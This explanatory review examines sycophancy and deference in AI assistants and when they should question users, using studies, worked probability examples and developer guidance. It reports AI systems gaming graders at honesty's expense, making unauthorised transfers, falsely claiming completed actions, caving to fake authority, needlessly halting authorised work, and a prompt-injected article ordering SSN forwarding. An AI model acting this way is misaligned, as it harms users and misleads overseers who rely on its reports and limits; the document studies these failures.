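Explaining an error could make later checks easier as well as restore trust. If a chatbot explains that it got a reservation wrong because it confused two time zones, the user knows to check the other times it gave. The explanation has to be true, though, because a plausible but false one would lead the user to check the wrong things.

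Research is mixed on whether robots' apologies improve people's opinions of them. According to Kumar and colleagues' review, several studies found that a polite admission of fault helped, but in another, people viewed a robot more favourably when it ignored its errors than when it acknowledged or explained them.

### Invitations to check

An assistant can also suggest that the user verify its answer. Between people, such an invitation should make asking a question much less awkward. If Dana's colleague had circulated the report with the words "please check my figures", she would have been doing what he asked by questioning them. People feel less awkward about questioning a chatbot to begin with, so the invitation may work more as a reminder or as a hint that the answer is unreliable.

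Biswas and Lin found that when an answer suggested checking, the odds that users checked it rather than accepted it were 23 per cent higher, and the odds that they challenged it were 24 per cent higher. That would mean users questioned about 33 per cent of answers. The link is stronger than the one for hedging, but it has the same weakness, since assistants may suggest checking when users already have reason to doubt them.

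Those figures count only questions put to the chatbot. Someone who responds to "please verify this" by typing "are you sure?" is asking the same system that produced the claim. Others may have followed the suggestion by consulting an outside source, which would not appear in the records unless they returned with a correction. A standing notice that AI can make mistakes is even easier to ignore. Villavicencio and colleagues note that all the major platforms display such warnings, yet users often accept wrong answers without examining them.

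### What a challenge to a model reveals

Asking a chatbot about a doubtful figure is worthwhile only if its response depends on whether the figure is right. Suppose Dana thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the 2 per cent is wrong, and she objects to it. If the model backs down, the chance that the figure really was wrong is

$$\frac{p\,a}{p\,a + (1-p)\,b}$$

where a is how often the model backs down when it is wrong, and b is how often it backs down when it is right. The table compares three imaginary models:

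| Model | Backs down when wrong | Backs down when right | Chance the figure was wrong if it backs down | Chance the figure was wrong if it stands firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to the evidence | 80% | 10% | 47% | 2% |
| Gives way to almost any objection | 95% | 95% | 10% | 10% |
| Almost never gives way | 5% | 5% | 10% | 10% |

Dana learns a lot by challenging the first model and nothing by challenging the other two. Of those two, the one that usually retracts its figure is more dangerous if she takes the retraction as proof that the figure was wrong. In 100 such challenges, it would retract about 95 times, and the original figure would have been right in roughly 85 of those cases. She would be replacing good figures with bad ones while believing she was being careful.

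Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, questioned several models about mathematics problems, some of which had no solution, and then tried to correct the models. Some almost completely resisted correction, even when it was appropriate, while others were easy to manipulate. The models also behaved less predictably once a conversation went beyond a single exchange. A user who has learned how one model responds to correction therefore can't assume that another will respond the same way.

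Some AI agents never respond to a challenge. In *Agents Repair — or Just Reply?*, Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026) compared Moltbook, an online forum where AI agents post and reply to each other, with similar communities of people on Reddit. When someone disputed a comment, its author returned to the discussion 40.9 per cent of the time on Reddit but only 1.2 per cent of the time on Moltbook.

The few agents that did return often dealt with the objection properly. In a follow-up test, an agent had to be shown the criticism itself, not just notified of a reply. Zhang and colleagues therefore blame the forum's design rather than the models' ability to correct themselves. Their results come from one platform in its first weeks, but they show that an overseer who raises a doubt with an agent also needs to make sure the agent receives it.

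How a user phrases a doubt can also affect the answer. In Ibrahim and colleagues' tests, stating a wrong belief alongside a question made even the original models less accurate. If Dana tells the chatbot that she thinks the rate is closer to 6 per cent, it may agree just because she said so. If she asks "Where does the 2 per cent come from?" instead, she reveals less about the answer she expects and requests a source she can open herself.

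## Why do AI assistants let doubtful claims and suspicious instructions pass?

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate a user at the expense of accuracy. It looks like the politeness that stops people from asking awkward questions, and some researchers describe it that way. An assistant can also accept a wrong figure because it didn't notice the error, had no way to check it, or learned in training to finish tasks rather than pause over them.

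### What a social cost can mean for a model

An AI assistant can learn to avoid questioning people even if it feels no embarrassment. Developers train assistants partly on judgements of their replies, so if raters or users dislike replies that question them, training makes such replies rarer.

An assistant that has learned only to avoid displeasing users would likely skip the checks that users can see but still do the ones they can't. If a user who says he is the finance director gives it a new bank account, it would compare the account with the one on file but not ask him to prove who he is. An assistant that has learned to finish quickly would likely skip both checks.

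### How ratings turn into agreement

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers adjust a model towards replies that people prefer. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows when this training makes a model agree more often with users' mistakes.

The process starts with raters, who compare pairs of replies to the same message and pick the better one. Developers then train a separate reward model to score replies, so that the difference between two scores predicts how often raters would pick one over the other. Finally, they train the assistant to write higher-scoring replies without straying too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the chance of each reply becomes

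$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where x is the user's message, y is a reply, r is the reply's score and β is how hard the training pushes towards high scores.

Suppose a user wrongly states that a supplier's defect rate is 2 per cent. The original model agrees 30 per cent of the time and otherwise corrects the figure. If raters prefer the agreeing reply in three comparisons out of four, a standard reward model scores it higher by ln 3, or about 1.1. With β = 1, training triples the odds of agreement from 3:7 to 9:7, so the model agrees 56 per cent of the time. With β = 2, it agrees 79 per cent of the time. If raters had preferred the correction by the same margin, training with β = 1 would have reduced agreement to 12.5 per cent.

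The same training has little effect on a model that was already sure of the answer. If it agreed with the mistake 1 per cent of the time before training, tripling the odds raises that to only about 3 per cent.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement above correction, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the language model's first reply. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. When the researchers generated several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

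The reward models therefore scored the correction higher more often than not, and the same training can make a model more sycophantic on some questions and more truthful on others. Raters may prefer a reply that agrees with the user because it saves the user's face, or because they share the user's mistake and think the reply is correct. Shapira and colleagues suspect that training produces more sycophancy when the people who write the questions also rate the answers, but they haven't tested this.

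### Siding with the grader

Developers also train models with automated graders, such as programs that test whether code works. A model may then learn to satisfy the grader even when its users or developers want something else.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for reward-seeking in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other copy's stated the reverse. They then gave the copies a coding task that made them choose between keeping a promise of honesty and finishing the work.

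| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when taught that the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when taught that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the late version's behaviour depended far more on what it had learned about the grader. Tests of coding style showed a similar upward trend.

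A model that behaves this way could skip a check even if it had no tendency to spare the user's feelings. The invoice assistant might have learned to pay at once if its graders had rewarded completed payments and ignored whether anyone verified the account. But the late version broke its promise much less often when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. A grader that rewarded sensible checks might make a model more careful, at least where the model expects a grader. These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the results don't show how often the assistants people use behave like this.

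### Protecting the user's face

In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) apply Goffman's idea of face to language models. They define social sycophancy as excessive protection of the user's face and built a test called ELEPHANT to measure it. They gave eight models 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had already answered, and used GPT-4o to label the replies.

| Feature of the reply | Models | People |
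|---|---|---|
| Reassures the user without criticism | 76% | 22% |
| Uses hedged or indirect language | 87% | 20% |
| Suggests only ways to cope or reflect | 53% | 17% |
| Accepts the assumptions in the question | 90% | 60% |

A longboarder who had had some bad falls and near misses with cars asked how to become more fearless. A human adviser replied that the fear was healthy, while GPT-4o offered ways to rebuild confidence. GPT-4o's reply is a case of accommodation because it is based on the longboarder's assumption that they should be less afraid.

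Cheng and colleagues also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. When the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster in 42 per cent of cases on average. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) describes a later version of ELEPHANT that measures four dimensions of sycophancy instead of five behaviours.

These results show that the models' replies protected face more than the human replies did, but they don't show that this is why the models accept bad assumptions. The human replies often came from strangers online, who may be blunter than friends or colleagues. The models were also older ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

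Cheng and colleagues looked for a cause in three training datasets that mark some replies as preferred to others. The preferred replies contained more reassurance and more indirect language, but they were no more likely to accept the question's assumptions. A preference for gentle replies therefore explains the models' tone better than their failure to challenge a premise. When told to challenge assumptions, GPT-4o did so more often but superficially, without the useful objections that people had raised. That suggests it had trouble working out what was wrong with the question.

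Gentle wording can still convey a criticism. Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, had people and models give feedback on performances such as a piano recital. When asked to be informative about a bad performance, people often said that it "was bad", while models sometimes used softer wording such as "wasn't terrible", though the performer learns something from either phrase. When both could write freely, human judges preferred the models' feedback to other people's in 66 per cent of comparisons. Raters who prefer tactful corrections are not rewarding models for leaving corrections out.

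### How users word a false belief

Models may accept a claim in one form and reject it in another. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on 17 ways of expressing a false belief. They told a model, for example, that London is the capital of France, then asked whether the capital was London and whether it was Paris. They counted only facts that the model had got right without the false statement, so ignorance can't explain the errors.

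In another version of the paper, with 19 types of wording, Du and colleagues found that models were more likely than average to accept a false belief if the user put it as a command ("Remember that London is the capital of France"), cited an authority, wrote formally or spoke as if to a child. They were less likely to accept it if the user wrote that London "might be" the capital, asked "Isn't London the capital of France?" or attributed the belief to a brother.

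The success of "Remember that" fits Lewis's account of accommodation, because the phrase takes the claim for granted. But models were not significantly more likely than average to accept a claim that appeared only as background to another point, as in Dana's question about the supplier's contract. Any sensible listener gives less weight to a speaker who sounds unsure, so the weakness of "might be" does not show that models protect confident users' feelings.

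Larger models tended to accept fewer false beliefs than smaller ones, and models trained to follow instructions usually accepted fewer than versions without that training, so this training doesn't always make models more agreeable. All the models were fairly small, with at most 30 billion parameters. The false beliefs also concerned facts the models had already learned, whereas a model has no such knowledge of the defect rate of Dana's supplier.

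Models can also fact-check a claim when they haven't been asked to. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (2026) tested whether ten models could confirm that a user held a stated belief, true or not. Many replies fact-checked the belief instead, and these replies were less accurate when the belief was false. Telling the models not to fact-check improved their overall accuracy. Models that were generally reluctant to question users would be unlikely to make this mistake.

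### Good corrections and bad ones

In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with simulated users who were sometimes right, because a model that always resists its user is no better at judging claims than one that always gives way. They chose questions that each model answered consistently, some correctly and some incorrectly. The simulated user then argued for a wrong answer if the model had been right, and for the right answer if it had been wrong.

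Two versions of GPT-6 gave way to a wrong user in at most 25 per cent of conversations. Three small Ministral models did so in 53 to 81 per cent, depending on the model and the kind of pressure, and Llama 3.3 in 96 to 100 per cent. The researchers measured how well each model told good corrections from bad ones with the formula

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where H is how often the model gives way when the user is right, F is how often it gives way when the user is wrong, and z converts each share into a position on a normal curve. A model that gives way to 80 per cent of right users and 20 per cent of wrong ones scores 1.7. One that gives way to 95 and 80 per cent scores only 0.8, even though it accepts more of the valid corrections. The GPT-6 models scored between 1.5 and 1.8, and the Ministral models below 0.9.

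Llama's behaviour looks like deference. When the user asked it to double-check a correct answer, it changed the answer only 4 per cent of the time, so it wasn't simply unsure. But unlike this request, the users' disagreements always suggested another answer.

Stronger wording from users had no clear effect on most of the models, and it made the GPT-6 models less likely to give way. If models deferred to people in the way politeness theory predicts, they should have given way more often to forceful users and to those who claimed greater expertise. Citing a textbook had more effect, making five of the seven models more likely to concede than plain disagreement did. The models couldn't open the textbook, and when the user was wrong, the textbook didn't exist. They seem to have conceded more because they misjudged the citation as evidence than because they were reluctant to disagree.

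### Agreeing with another model

Models also defer to each other. In *Sycophancy Undermines Epistemic Vigilance in Cooperative Vision-Language Tasks*, Sarkar, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave two models one picture each and had them work out through conversation whether the pictures differed. The models often overlooked key evidence in their own picture and agreed with their partner, showing a lack of what Sperber calls epistemic vigilance.

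The researchers then adjusted the models' internal activity in a direction they had learned from unrelated examples of sycophancy. This reduced the errors, which suggests that the models hadn't simply failed to detect the evidence. But the adjustment could also have made them more likely to disagree about anything, which would reduce errors whenever the pictures differed.

The two models had the same job, so the experiment can't show whether rank matters. Researchers could test that by calling one model the supervisor and the other its assistant, and giving them the same pictures as before. If the assistant agreed with more of the supervisor's mistakes than an equal partner did, it might be deferring to rank or assuming that supervisors know more. Describing the supervisor as senior but no better at reading pictures would help separate these explanations.

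This matters for oversight because developers can use one model to review another's work. A reviewing model is a poor check if it disregards its own evidence whenever the other model sounds confident, even if neither could be embarrassed by a disagreement.

### Noticing who stands to gain

When Dana's colleague mentions that his bonus depends on the supplier, she has a reason to trust his figure less. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, tested whether models make the same adjustment. They compared the models' judgements with a mathematical account in which a speaker values each outcome as

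$$\lambda R_L + (1-\lambda) R_S$$

where R<sub>L</sub> is the benefit to the listener, R<sub>S</sub> is the benefit to the speaker and λ runs from 0 for a selfish speaker to 1 for a selfless one.

Suppose supplier A is worth 10 to Dana and nothing to her colleague, while supplier B is worth 4 to her and 10 to him. If he is fairly selfish, with λ = 0.2, he values A at 2 and B at 8.8, so he recommends B. If he is generous, with λ = 0.9, he values A at 9 and B at 4.6, so he recommends A. Dana should therefore give his advice less weight if she thinks he is selfish and knows he gains from B.

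In short scenarios that spelled out the speaker's incentive, the best models followed this logic closely. Their judgements correlated with the mathematical account at roughly 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match. Three models designed to reason before answering did worse, at 0.3 to 0.7. Wu and colleagues then gave three of the stronger models transcripts of 300 real sponsored segments from YouTube videos and asked how good the products were. The correlations fell below 0.2.

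Distraction is a more likely explanation for that fall than politeness, since the YouTubers weren't in the conversation and a sceptical answer would have offended nobody. The models generally did better with short transcripts than with long ones, and a reminder to consider the channel's intentions and incentives usually helped. With GPT-4o, the reminder raised one correlation from about zero to 0.31. Even with the reminder, these older models did far worse than in the simple scenarios. They could allow for a motive when somebody pointed it out, but often failed to when they had to notice it themselves in a sales pitch.

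### Claimed authority and missing permission

The invoice assistant has to judge an instruction as well as a claim. Its situation resembles Basta and colleagues' second study, in which the same seven models worked as customer-service agents and could change an account's email address only if the system reported that the user had passed verification. Simulated users without valid verification pressed for the change by claiming authority, citing sources, repeating the demand or saying that others agreed.

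Five of the models never made the change in 960 such conversations each. One of the five, Llama, had abandoned nearly all its correct answers under pressure, so a model that gives way in an argument will not necessarily break a rule.

The smallest model, Ministral 3B, broke the policy in 58 of 672 conversations. Forty-five of those followed a claim of authority, which worked 36 per cent of the time, while no other kind of pressure worked more than 5 per cent. Ministral 8B rarely acted without verification, but it told a fifth of the verified users that it had changed their address when it hadn't. That reply would please the user for a while, but the model may just have been bad at using its tools.

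These agents had an easier job than the invoice assistant. A system message told them whether the user had passed verification, so they didn't have to become suspicious or ask an awkward question. The researchers also dropped any case that a model had failed without pressure, except with Ministral 8B, which had failed them all. The results show that most of these models can stick to a clear rule, but not that they would think to check without one.

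An agent may also give a written rule more weight than its user's claim to have permission. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026), agents had to check the free disk space on a server that displayed a notice telling them to stay out. Some prompts said the owner had authorised the check, but Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, treated the notice as more authoritative and stopped. If the owner had given permission, this caution would have delayed harmless work.

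Often no rule or notice tells the agent what the user would forbid, and it can find out only by asking. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) tests this with a simulated user who is too busy to watch the agent but answers when it gets in touch. Each task comes with a list of actions the user doesn't authorise. An agent that never asks can take these actions without meeting any objection, much as the invoice assistant would if the real finance director were in a meeting.

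Models are more likely to refuse a request that reveals a harmful purpose. The invoice request reveals none, because paying a supplier is ordinary work. The payment is harmful only if the account belongs to a thief. Training a model to refuse harmful requests may therefore do little to make it question requests that might be harmful.

### A shop that gave too many discounts

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a modified version of Claude called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, with real customers and real money. Mischievous employees goaded it into selling products, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business.

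According to the technology news site The Decoder, customers could talk Claudius into discounts and free goods in Slack messages. Claudius sometimes recognised that its prices made no sense, but never stuck to a change for long. It seems to have learned to please whoever was asking.

Other mistakes don't fit that explanation. Claudius also turned down $100 for a product worth $15, when accepting would have pleased the customer and made a large profit, so it may just have been bad at business. It also consistently refused requests for illegal or sensitive products, so it was able to say no. But a discount on a metal cube is much less obviously something to refuse, particularly for a model trained to be helpful.

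In the second phase, newer models, better tools and more bureaucracy made the shop profitable, although The Decoder reports that people could still manipulate it. Because Anthropic made these changes together, it's unclear whether Claudius had become less eager to please or better informed. The customers were employees who enjoyed testing it, and ordinary shoppers might have tried fewer tricks.

### Seeing a problem and carrying on

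If assistants let problems pass only because they lack information, they should stop doing so once they have it. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. Each pair consisted of a task with no problems and a version with a single change, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or two conflicting records, that meant the agent should refuse or ask for clarification.

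On average, the models correctly handled 80.6 per cent of tasks where they should have acted, but only 59.1 per cent of tasks where they should have stopped. When the problem emerged only during the work, 74 per cent of failures came after the warning sign had appeared in a tool's output, so most of the agents that failed had the information they needed.

Some agents clearly recognised the significance of the information they had but still went ahead. GPT-5.4 repeated a label marking a document as confidential and then reproduced the protected content. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made unauthorised transfers of $500 after acknowledging that the tool for verifying them was missing. An invoice assistant that behaved this way could mention that the account had changed and pay anyway.

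Agents that carry on after seeing a problem might be avoiding an awkward message to the user, or they might have learned to finish whatever they start. If politeness were the main obstacle, agents should do worse with contradictory instructions than with conflicting evidence, because it is more embarrassing for a user to be told that his instructions contradict each other than that two files disagree. The models got both versions of the task right in 33 per cent of pairs with contradictory instructions and 28 per cent of pairs with conflicting evidence. The two kinds of task may differ in difficulty for other reasons, but these results show no sign that agents were trying to avoid embarrassing the user.

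A habit of finishing tasks is a better explanation, though the habit isn't inevitable. Claude Opus 4.7 was slightly better at stopping when it should (79.0 per cent) than at acting when it should (76.5 per cent). Newer models from several companies may do better.

### Having a way to ask

Some agents may fail to ask because their software doesn't make asking an obvious option. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) studied agents that received incomplete instructions for managing computer systems. When they stopped, they either asked the user a question or left the work undone without explanation, and they hardly ever refused outright. One model asked three times as often in OpenAI's Codex software as in a rival program called OpenCode. The paper suggests this is because Codex gives the agent an explicit tool for asking the user, though it didn't test that tool separately. Still, a threefold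 difference in the same model shows that a reluctance built into the model can't fully explain why agents don't ask.

The wording of an agent's instructions also affects how often it asks for approval. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) tested two small models with a prompt containing the vague sentence "Some actions need approval." When that sentence was replaced with one telling the agents to seek approval only where the rules or the user's request required it, unnecessary requests fell from 278 to 112 in 1,920 runs, while necessary requests hardly changed. The unclear sentence had made the agents ask too often, whereas fear of annoying people would make them ask too rarely.

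Asking the user isn't always the best check. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) proposes a "look-or-ask" standard that lets an agent act on an unclear request once it has settled each doubtful point by looking or by asking the user. The agent may also tell the user afterwards if the action can still be undone. The invoice assistant can meet this standard by looking at the account on file, but without access to that file it would have to rely on the user's word.

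### Giving a model permission to disagree

If a model knows its user is wrong and agrees only to be polite, permission to disagree should help it resist mistaken users while still accepting valid corrections. Basta and colleagues tested this by instructing three models to treat a user's claim as a reason to re-check an answer, and to change the answer only if an argument or fact survived the re-check.

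Under this instruction, Llama deferred to mistaken users who claimed authority 11 per cent of the time, down from 97 per cent. But it also accepted only 38 per cent of valid corrections from users who claimed authority, down from 99 per cent. GPT-6 Luna deferred less often to both mistaken and correct users and got no better at telling them apart, while Ministral 3B hardly changed.

Llama became somewhat better at distinguishing users who were right from those who were wrong, so deference probably accounts for part of its earlier behaviour. The other two models needed a better way to judge who was right. Similarly, a bolder invoice assistant could refuse the payment but would still be unable to determine whether the new account belonged to the supplier.

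## When should an assistant question its user, and how do users react?

An assistant that doesn't know whether a new bank account belongs to a supplier needs to check, most obviously by asking the user. But an assistant that questioned every instruction would be nearly useless, so developers publish guidance on when their models should take users at their word.

### What developers tell their models

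OpenAI trains its models to follow the Model Spec, a document of principles and examples. In the 27 October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) tells models to assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous and to avoid "unnecessary or trivial clarifying questions". In one example, a user types only "legal insider trading". The approved reply explains how company insiders may lawfully trade shares, while the disapproved one refuses because insider trading is illegal.

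OpenAI says a model should "err on the side of asking" before doing anything potentially harmful if an instruction seems at odds with what the user wants or contains a likely slip, such as a missing "not", or if it's unclear where the instruction came from. For example, a user pastes in an article on productivity and asks for help summarising it in an email. The article ends with an instruction to search the user's email for "SSN" (Social Security number) and forward any matches to an outside address. In the approved reply, the assistant drafts the summary and asks whether the user meant the last part or copied it from the web page by accident.

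That question is easy to ask politely because any doubt it expresses is about whoever wrote the web page, whereas the invoice assistant would be doubting its own user.

OpenAI handles some claims of authority by ranking instructions according to how they reach the model. Its own fixed rules come first, then its system messages, the instructions of the developer who built the application, and the user's messages. Web pages and attached files have no authority unless someone higher in the ranking grants it. A user who types that he is the finance director still has only a user's authority. If the developer's instructions require a call to the supplier before any change of bank details, he can't waive the call from the chat window, even if he is the director. Without such a rule, the ranking doesn't help the assistant decide whether he is telling the truth.

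OpenAI tells models to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking a clarifying question. Models should first look for the missing information in the context, files or the web, so the invoice assistant should open the supplier's record before it asks anyone. When a wrong guess would do little harm, the model can state its assumption instead of asking. For example, a user who asks about colleges in Rochester gets a list for the city in New York, with an offer to cover a different Rochester.

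OpenAI lists financial transactions among the actions a model may be unable to undo. When a model asks a user to confirm such an action, it should explain what it will send, who will receive it and whether anything looks unusual. However, OpenAI also lets models take steps that are "logically necessary" to a request without waiting for approval, and paying the new account is logically necessary to an instruction to pay it. The advice to ask when an instruction's origin is unclear should take precedence, because OpenAI gives it the highest level of authority and treats the permission to take necessary steps as a guideline. But OpenAI's examples of unclear origins are pasted text and a tampered web page, so a model would have to infer that the same reasoning applies to a person using a false name.

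Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude on 21 January 2026. The University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* describes it as an 84-page document, written mainly for Claude, that explains the reasoning behind the values Anthropic wants Claude to hold. Its priorities include being "broadly safe", which means not undermining appropriate human oversight of AI, and "broadly ethical", which includes honesty. An honest assistant shouldn't tell Dana that 2 per cent is right if its records show 6. But these two priorities alone don't settle whether the assistant should hold up an urgent payment.

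OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list a newer version of the Model Spec, dated 18 August 2026, which clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. The Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and the company acknowledges that they don't yet fully follow it. Outsiders can find it hard to tell how closely they do. According to GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.3 Codex, a programming model, doesn't clearly evaluate whether the model pauses for clarification or approval when it should.

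### The case for holding back

Almost everyone who asks an assistant to pay an invoice is making an honest request. Questioning them delays the payment, and a firm that pays late can lose an early-payment discount or a supplier's goodwill. The question can also make an honest person feel suspected. An overly suspicious model annoys more people than an overly suspicious clerk does, because the clerk deals with only one office.

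An assistant may also suspect some groups of users more than others. If it treats clumsy English or a message sent at 3 a.m. as a sign of fraud, it will more often question people who write in a second language or work night shifts, even if they are just as honest as everyone else.

Too many questions can also make users less safe. OpenAI warns that people who have to confirm trivial actions may get into the habit of confirming everything. A finance director who has approved forty harmless requests in a morning may approve the forty-first without reading it.

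Some critics think models already question too much. Larson, in *Premises, Problems, and the Conversational Blind Spot of Language Models*, distinguishes between deciding whether to accept a premise and working out what follows from it. When a doctor says that a biopsy confirmed skin cancer, people move on to treatment and prognosis. Models, he argues, often go back to asking whether there was a diagnosis. He blames training that rewards caution, which he says produces models that reason well about the wrong question.

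Larson gives no figures, and his complaint seems to conflict with Cheng and colleagues' finding that models usually accept the assumptions in requests for personal advice. Both could be right if models question the wrong premises. They could be challenging patients who have a biopsy result when they should be challenging people like the longboarder who wanted to be more fearless.

Larson's distinction suggests that an assistant giving advice need not choose between questioning a premise and accepting it. If someone asks whether a supplier with a 2 per cent defect rate should get a three-year or five-year contract, the assistant can answer on that basis and add that its records show 6 per cent, so the user gets both without waiting. This doesn't work for a payment, because the assistant can't send £38,000 on the condition that the account turns out to be genuine.

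Tests of AI agents provide some evidence that they can be too cautious. In the AgentAbstain experiments, Claude Opus 4.7 was better than the average model at stopping when it should, but slightly worse at completing tasks that had no problem. Some of those failures may have been ordinary mistakes rather than needless refusals. Developers may be able to prevent some needless questions by writing clearer instructions, since vague instructions made small models ask for approval too often.

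### Most people questioned are honest

Even a good check will mostly flag honest people if dishonest requests are rare. Suppose that 1 request in 1,000 is illegitimate, and that an assistant's check flags 90 per cent of those and 2 per cent of the rest. These numbers are invented, as are the others in this example. Out of 100,000 requests, the result would be:

| | Illegitimate | Honest |
|---|---|---|
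| Flagged | 90 | 1,998 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 97,902 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 |

If the assistant questions everyone it flags, it questions 2,088 people, and about 96 per cent of them are honest. In general, the chance that a flagged request is illegitimate is

$$\frac{p\,h}{p\,h + (1-p)\,f}$$

where p is the share of all requests that are illegitimate, h is the share of illegitimate requests that the check flags, and f is the share of honest requests that it flags by mistake. Here that chance is 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.01998), or about 4 per cent.

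An honest employee who makes 20 requests a day would face about 100 unjustified questions in a working year of 250 days. If the check questioned honest people a tenth as often, so that f fell to 0.2 per cent, the employee would face about 10 a year, but 69 per cent of the people questioned would still be honest.

The kind of request makes a bigger difference. Suppose 1 in 20 urgent instructions to pay a new bank account is fraudulent. With the original check, about 70 per cent of the people questioned would be dishonest. An assistant that questions these payments but not routine ones would therefore offend far fewer honest people for each fraud it catches.

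Looking something up before asking would also spare honest users unnecessary questions. Suppose the assistant privately checks each of the 2,088 flagged requests against the firm's records, and this clears 90 per cent of the honest ones but also wrongly clears 10 per cent of the illegitimate ones. It would then question about 200 honest people instead of 1,998, and 81 dishonest ones instead of 90. Whether this is worth letting nine more illegitimate requests through depends on how much harm they do.

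### How the harm changes the answer

Suppose each needless question costs an honest user £5 in lost time and irritation, and that a question always stops an illegitimate request. Without the private look-up, questioning everyone the check flags would cost honest users 1,998 × £5 = £9,990. Questioning everyone else as well would cost them another 97,902 × £5 = £489,510 and stop only the ten illegitimate requests the check missed.

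| Harm from each illegitimate request | Harm prevented by questioning flagged users | Extra harm prevented by questioning everyone else | Cheapest policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| £20 | £1,800 | £200 | Question nobody |
| £1,000 | £90,000 | £10,000 | Question flagged users |
| £38,000 | £3,420,000 | £380,000 | Question flagged users |
| £100,000 | £9,000,000 | £1,000,000 | Question everyone |

Questioning flagged users is worthwhile once each illegitimate request would do more than about £111 of harm. If the harm would exceed about £49,000, the assistant should question every user, even though 99.9 per cent of users are honest. A high share of honest people among those questioned therefore doesn't by itself show that an assistant asks too much.

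The calculation overstates the value of questions, because a fraudster can often answer them. If a question stopped only one illegitimate request in ten, the £111 threshold would rise to about £1,110. At £38,000, asking flagged users would still be worthwhile, but contacting the supplier would be much better if it stopped nine frauds in ten.

An assistant can sometimes limit the harm from a mistake instead of asking more questions. OpenAI tells models to prefer easily reversible steps, such as archiving emails instead of deleting them. If the invoice assistant could schedule the payment for the next morning and notify the firm's other director, a mistake would be less likely to cost £38,000. But the user wants the money sent within the hour, so he would notice the delay.

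The £5 cost per question is the least reliable number in the example. Users may get more annoyed with each question, so the hundredth in a year might cost much more than the first. A firm could estimate the cost by randomly varying how often its assistant asks and recording how many honest users abandon the task, switch the questions off or stop reading them.

### How people react to a machine's objection

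Two experiments tested how people react when a machine objects to what they want to do. In *What a Thing to Say!* (Mott, Fanganello and Williams, 2024), 31 people, mostly young adults from a university community, played a worker called Riley who is building a circuit with a colleague, Sam, and a robot. While Sam is out of the room, Riley makes improper requests of the robot. The mildest is to help with a harmless prank, and the worst is to hand over the code Sam needs to collect his pay. Riley also asks it to falsify the team's time and to agree that Sam is unqualified.

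The robot answered in four ways, based on Brown and Levinson's options for handling a face-threatening act. It could refuse bluntly, or apologise and cite a rule that "on this team, we don't ask such things". It could also take a more familiar tone, calling Riley "friend" and asking whether he was trying to get them into trouble, or only hint at disapproval by expressing surprise. Participants rated every combination of request and response from 1 to 7.

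| Robot's response | Harshness | Appropriateness | Likely effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt refusal | 4.95 | 5.11 | 5.32 |
| Apology citing a team rule | 2.19 | 5.85 | 5.00 |
| Familiar reproach | 3.27 | 4.62 | 4.12 |
| Hint | 2.93 | 4.62 | 3.65 |

Participants found the apology the least harsh and most appropriate response, and thought it would work nearly as well as the blunt refusal. The hint did badly, even though politeness theory treats hints as gentler than apologies. Mott and colleagues suggest that the robot's limited voice and expressions may have made the hint sound passive-aggressive. When Riley asked for Sam's pay code, participants found the blunt refusal about as appropriate as the apology, so people seem to accept a harsher answer when the request is worse.

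The familiar reproach was more sarcastic than warm, so its low scores don't show that warmth fails. The experiment also can't show which part of the apology helped, because it included "I am sorry", the rule and the word "we".

Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, studied chatbots that correct people's plans. In their study, 158 Americans each told a chatbot about two imagined plans, such as eating fast food despite having high blood pressure or watering plants with a hosepipe despite a need to save water. The chatbot's corrections were direct ("You should not use a hosepipe"), polite ("have you considered...") or written as if it had let a criticism slip and then hastily softened it.

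| Average rating out of 7 | Direct | Polite | Slip and correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Threat to freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Surprise | 2.26 | 1.87 | 2.52 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |

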